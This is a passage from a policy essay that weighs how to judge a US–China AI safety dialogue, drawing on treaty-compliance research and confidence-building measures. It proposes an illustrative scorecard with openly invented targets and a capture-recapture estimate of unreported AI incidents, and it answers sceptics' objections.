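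Past agreements are also an imperfect guide, because governments sign the ones they expect to keep. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states obey most treaties because most treaties require little that the states would not have done anyway. They proposed judging an agreement by its depth, meaning how much it changes what a state would otherwise have done. By this standard, a promise to exchange views on AI is shallow, and full compliance with it would be weak evidence that the arrangement works.

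Later research tried to separate the two effects. Members of the International Monetary Fund can choose to accept a rule against restricting payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that accepted the rule were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein, in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), also modelled which countries chose to accept it, and found that most of the apparent effect came from differences between those countries and the rest. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied by comparing similar countries that had and had not accepted the rule, and still found an effect. The disagreement shows that results can depend heavily on the comparison group even with decades of data on many countries, and there is only one American–Chinese dialogue on AI to study.

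Direct comparative evidence on confidence-building measures is thin. Marie-France Desjardins's *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996) reviewed efforts to spread them beyond Cold War Europe and warned that supporters were overselling them. The closest statistical study is Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), which examined how long peace lasted after 48 ceasefires in wars between states since 1946. After accounting for conditions that affect the chance of renewed fighting, such as how decisively the war had ended and how destructive it had been, Fortna found that stronger agreements made peace last longer. She singled out demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeeping and joint commissions for resolving disputes.

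Those four include joint commissions, the nearest equivalent to a standing AI working group that reviews incidents, but not hotlines or exchanges of information. This is a reason to give the working group a real task, but not a basis for predicting that it will succeed, because two countries that have just fought a war differ a lot from two that are competing over software.

### An illustrative scorecard

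The two governments could agree on a few measures of success before the channel opens, so that neither can choose flattering ones later. The targets below are invented.

| Measure | How to count it | Target | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply time in drills | Median and slowest time to acknowledge an unannounced test | Median of 1 hour, none over 3 | Staff may answer tests but lack permission to answer in a crisis |
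| Notified share of publicly known serious incidents | Incidents that met the threshold and later became public, and how many of them the governments had notified | 75% | Leaves out incidents that stayed secret |
| Delay in passing on a report | Hours from a company's report to the notice abroad | 24 hours | Leaves out the time the company took to notice |
| Warnings acted on | Share that led to a repaired flaw, a closed account or another confirmed step | 50% | A sender can raise it by choosing easy cases |
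| Meetings kept during disputes | Share of planned sessions held within a month of the date | 100% | Delegations may attend and say nothing |

An outside group should count the publicly known incidents, because the governments have an interest in a short list. With two lists, the group can also make a rough estimate of how many incidents are on neither. If the governments notify each other of n₁ incidents in a year, outsiders find n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

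N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If 6 incidents were notified, 8 were publicly known and 4 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 12. The two lists together contain 10, so about 2 incidents would be missing from both. Only 4 of the 8 publicly known incidents, or 50%, would have been notified, which is below the target. The formula assumes that the lists are independent. If journalists hear about an incident because officials are discussing the notice, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

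Expectations should also rise as the meetings continue. Before the November session, experts told VOA that it could count as a success if the two sides exchanged information about recent incidents, safety practices and their views of the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called this conversation the "low-hanging fruit". That is a fair standard for an early meeting, but by the sixth, the officials should be able to name something that someone did differently because of the talks.

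### What the sceptics say

Some critics think a dialogue could make the world less safe by persuading people that someone is dealing with the problem. The understanding on military AI is one reason for this concern, since headlines reported an agreement that neither government has put in writing. Some American politicians want much stronger action at home. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and said this "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA. A government that wanted to avoid such measures could cite its talks with China as a reason to wait, although the talks do not prevent either country from regulating its own companies. The best protection is for both governments to publish what the arrangement does not cover, along with the results of their drills, so that failures such as an unanswered test message are harder to present as successes.

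Others fear that China will use the meetings to gather intelligence. According to the Asia Society, when Chinese researchers argue that a serious safety assessment needs access to the system under study, people in Washington can easily hear a demand for American technology. Singer's answer is to limit what each side may share. Experts could discuss how to organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They would not disclose the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology, or how they prompt a model to reveal sensitive data. He also wants American officials to work closely with the developers, who know best what would give away a secret. These limits would not remove the risk entirely, since even a question can reveal what a government is worried about. The objection is strong against joint testing of unreleased models, but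 much weaker against a warning that an AI agent has entered a hospital's network, because the victim needs that information anyway.

The third complaint is that talks let either side put off a decision it wants to avoid. American critics suspect China of using dialogue to delay export controls. If that was the aim, it failed in November, when the United States issued its chip rule six months after agreeing to the dialogue. Delay is a more serious danger for the safety work itself, because officials can keep discussing definitions while models improve. A fixed review after two years would help, because the governments would then have to renew the arrangement based on its results or let it end.

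McGuire said that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He may be right about the next year or two. But an observer in 1969 could have drawn the same conclusion about naval cooperation with the Soviet Union, which took more than two years just to accept the American invitation to talk about incidents at sea.

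McGuire himself thinks dialogue can help the two governments understand the risks and build confidence between them. They have not yet opened the channel they promised in September. They could do so even without further agreement, because it would require staff and written procedures but no new concession from either president.
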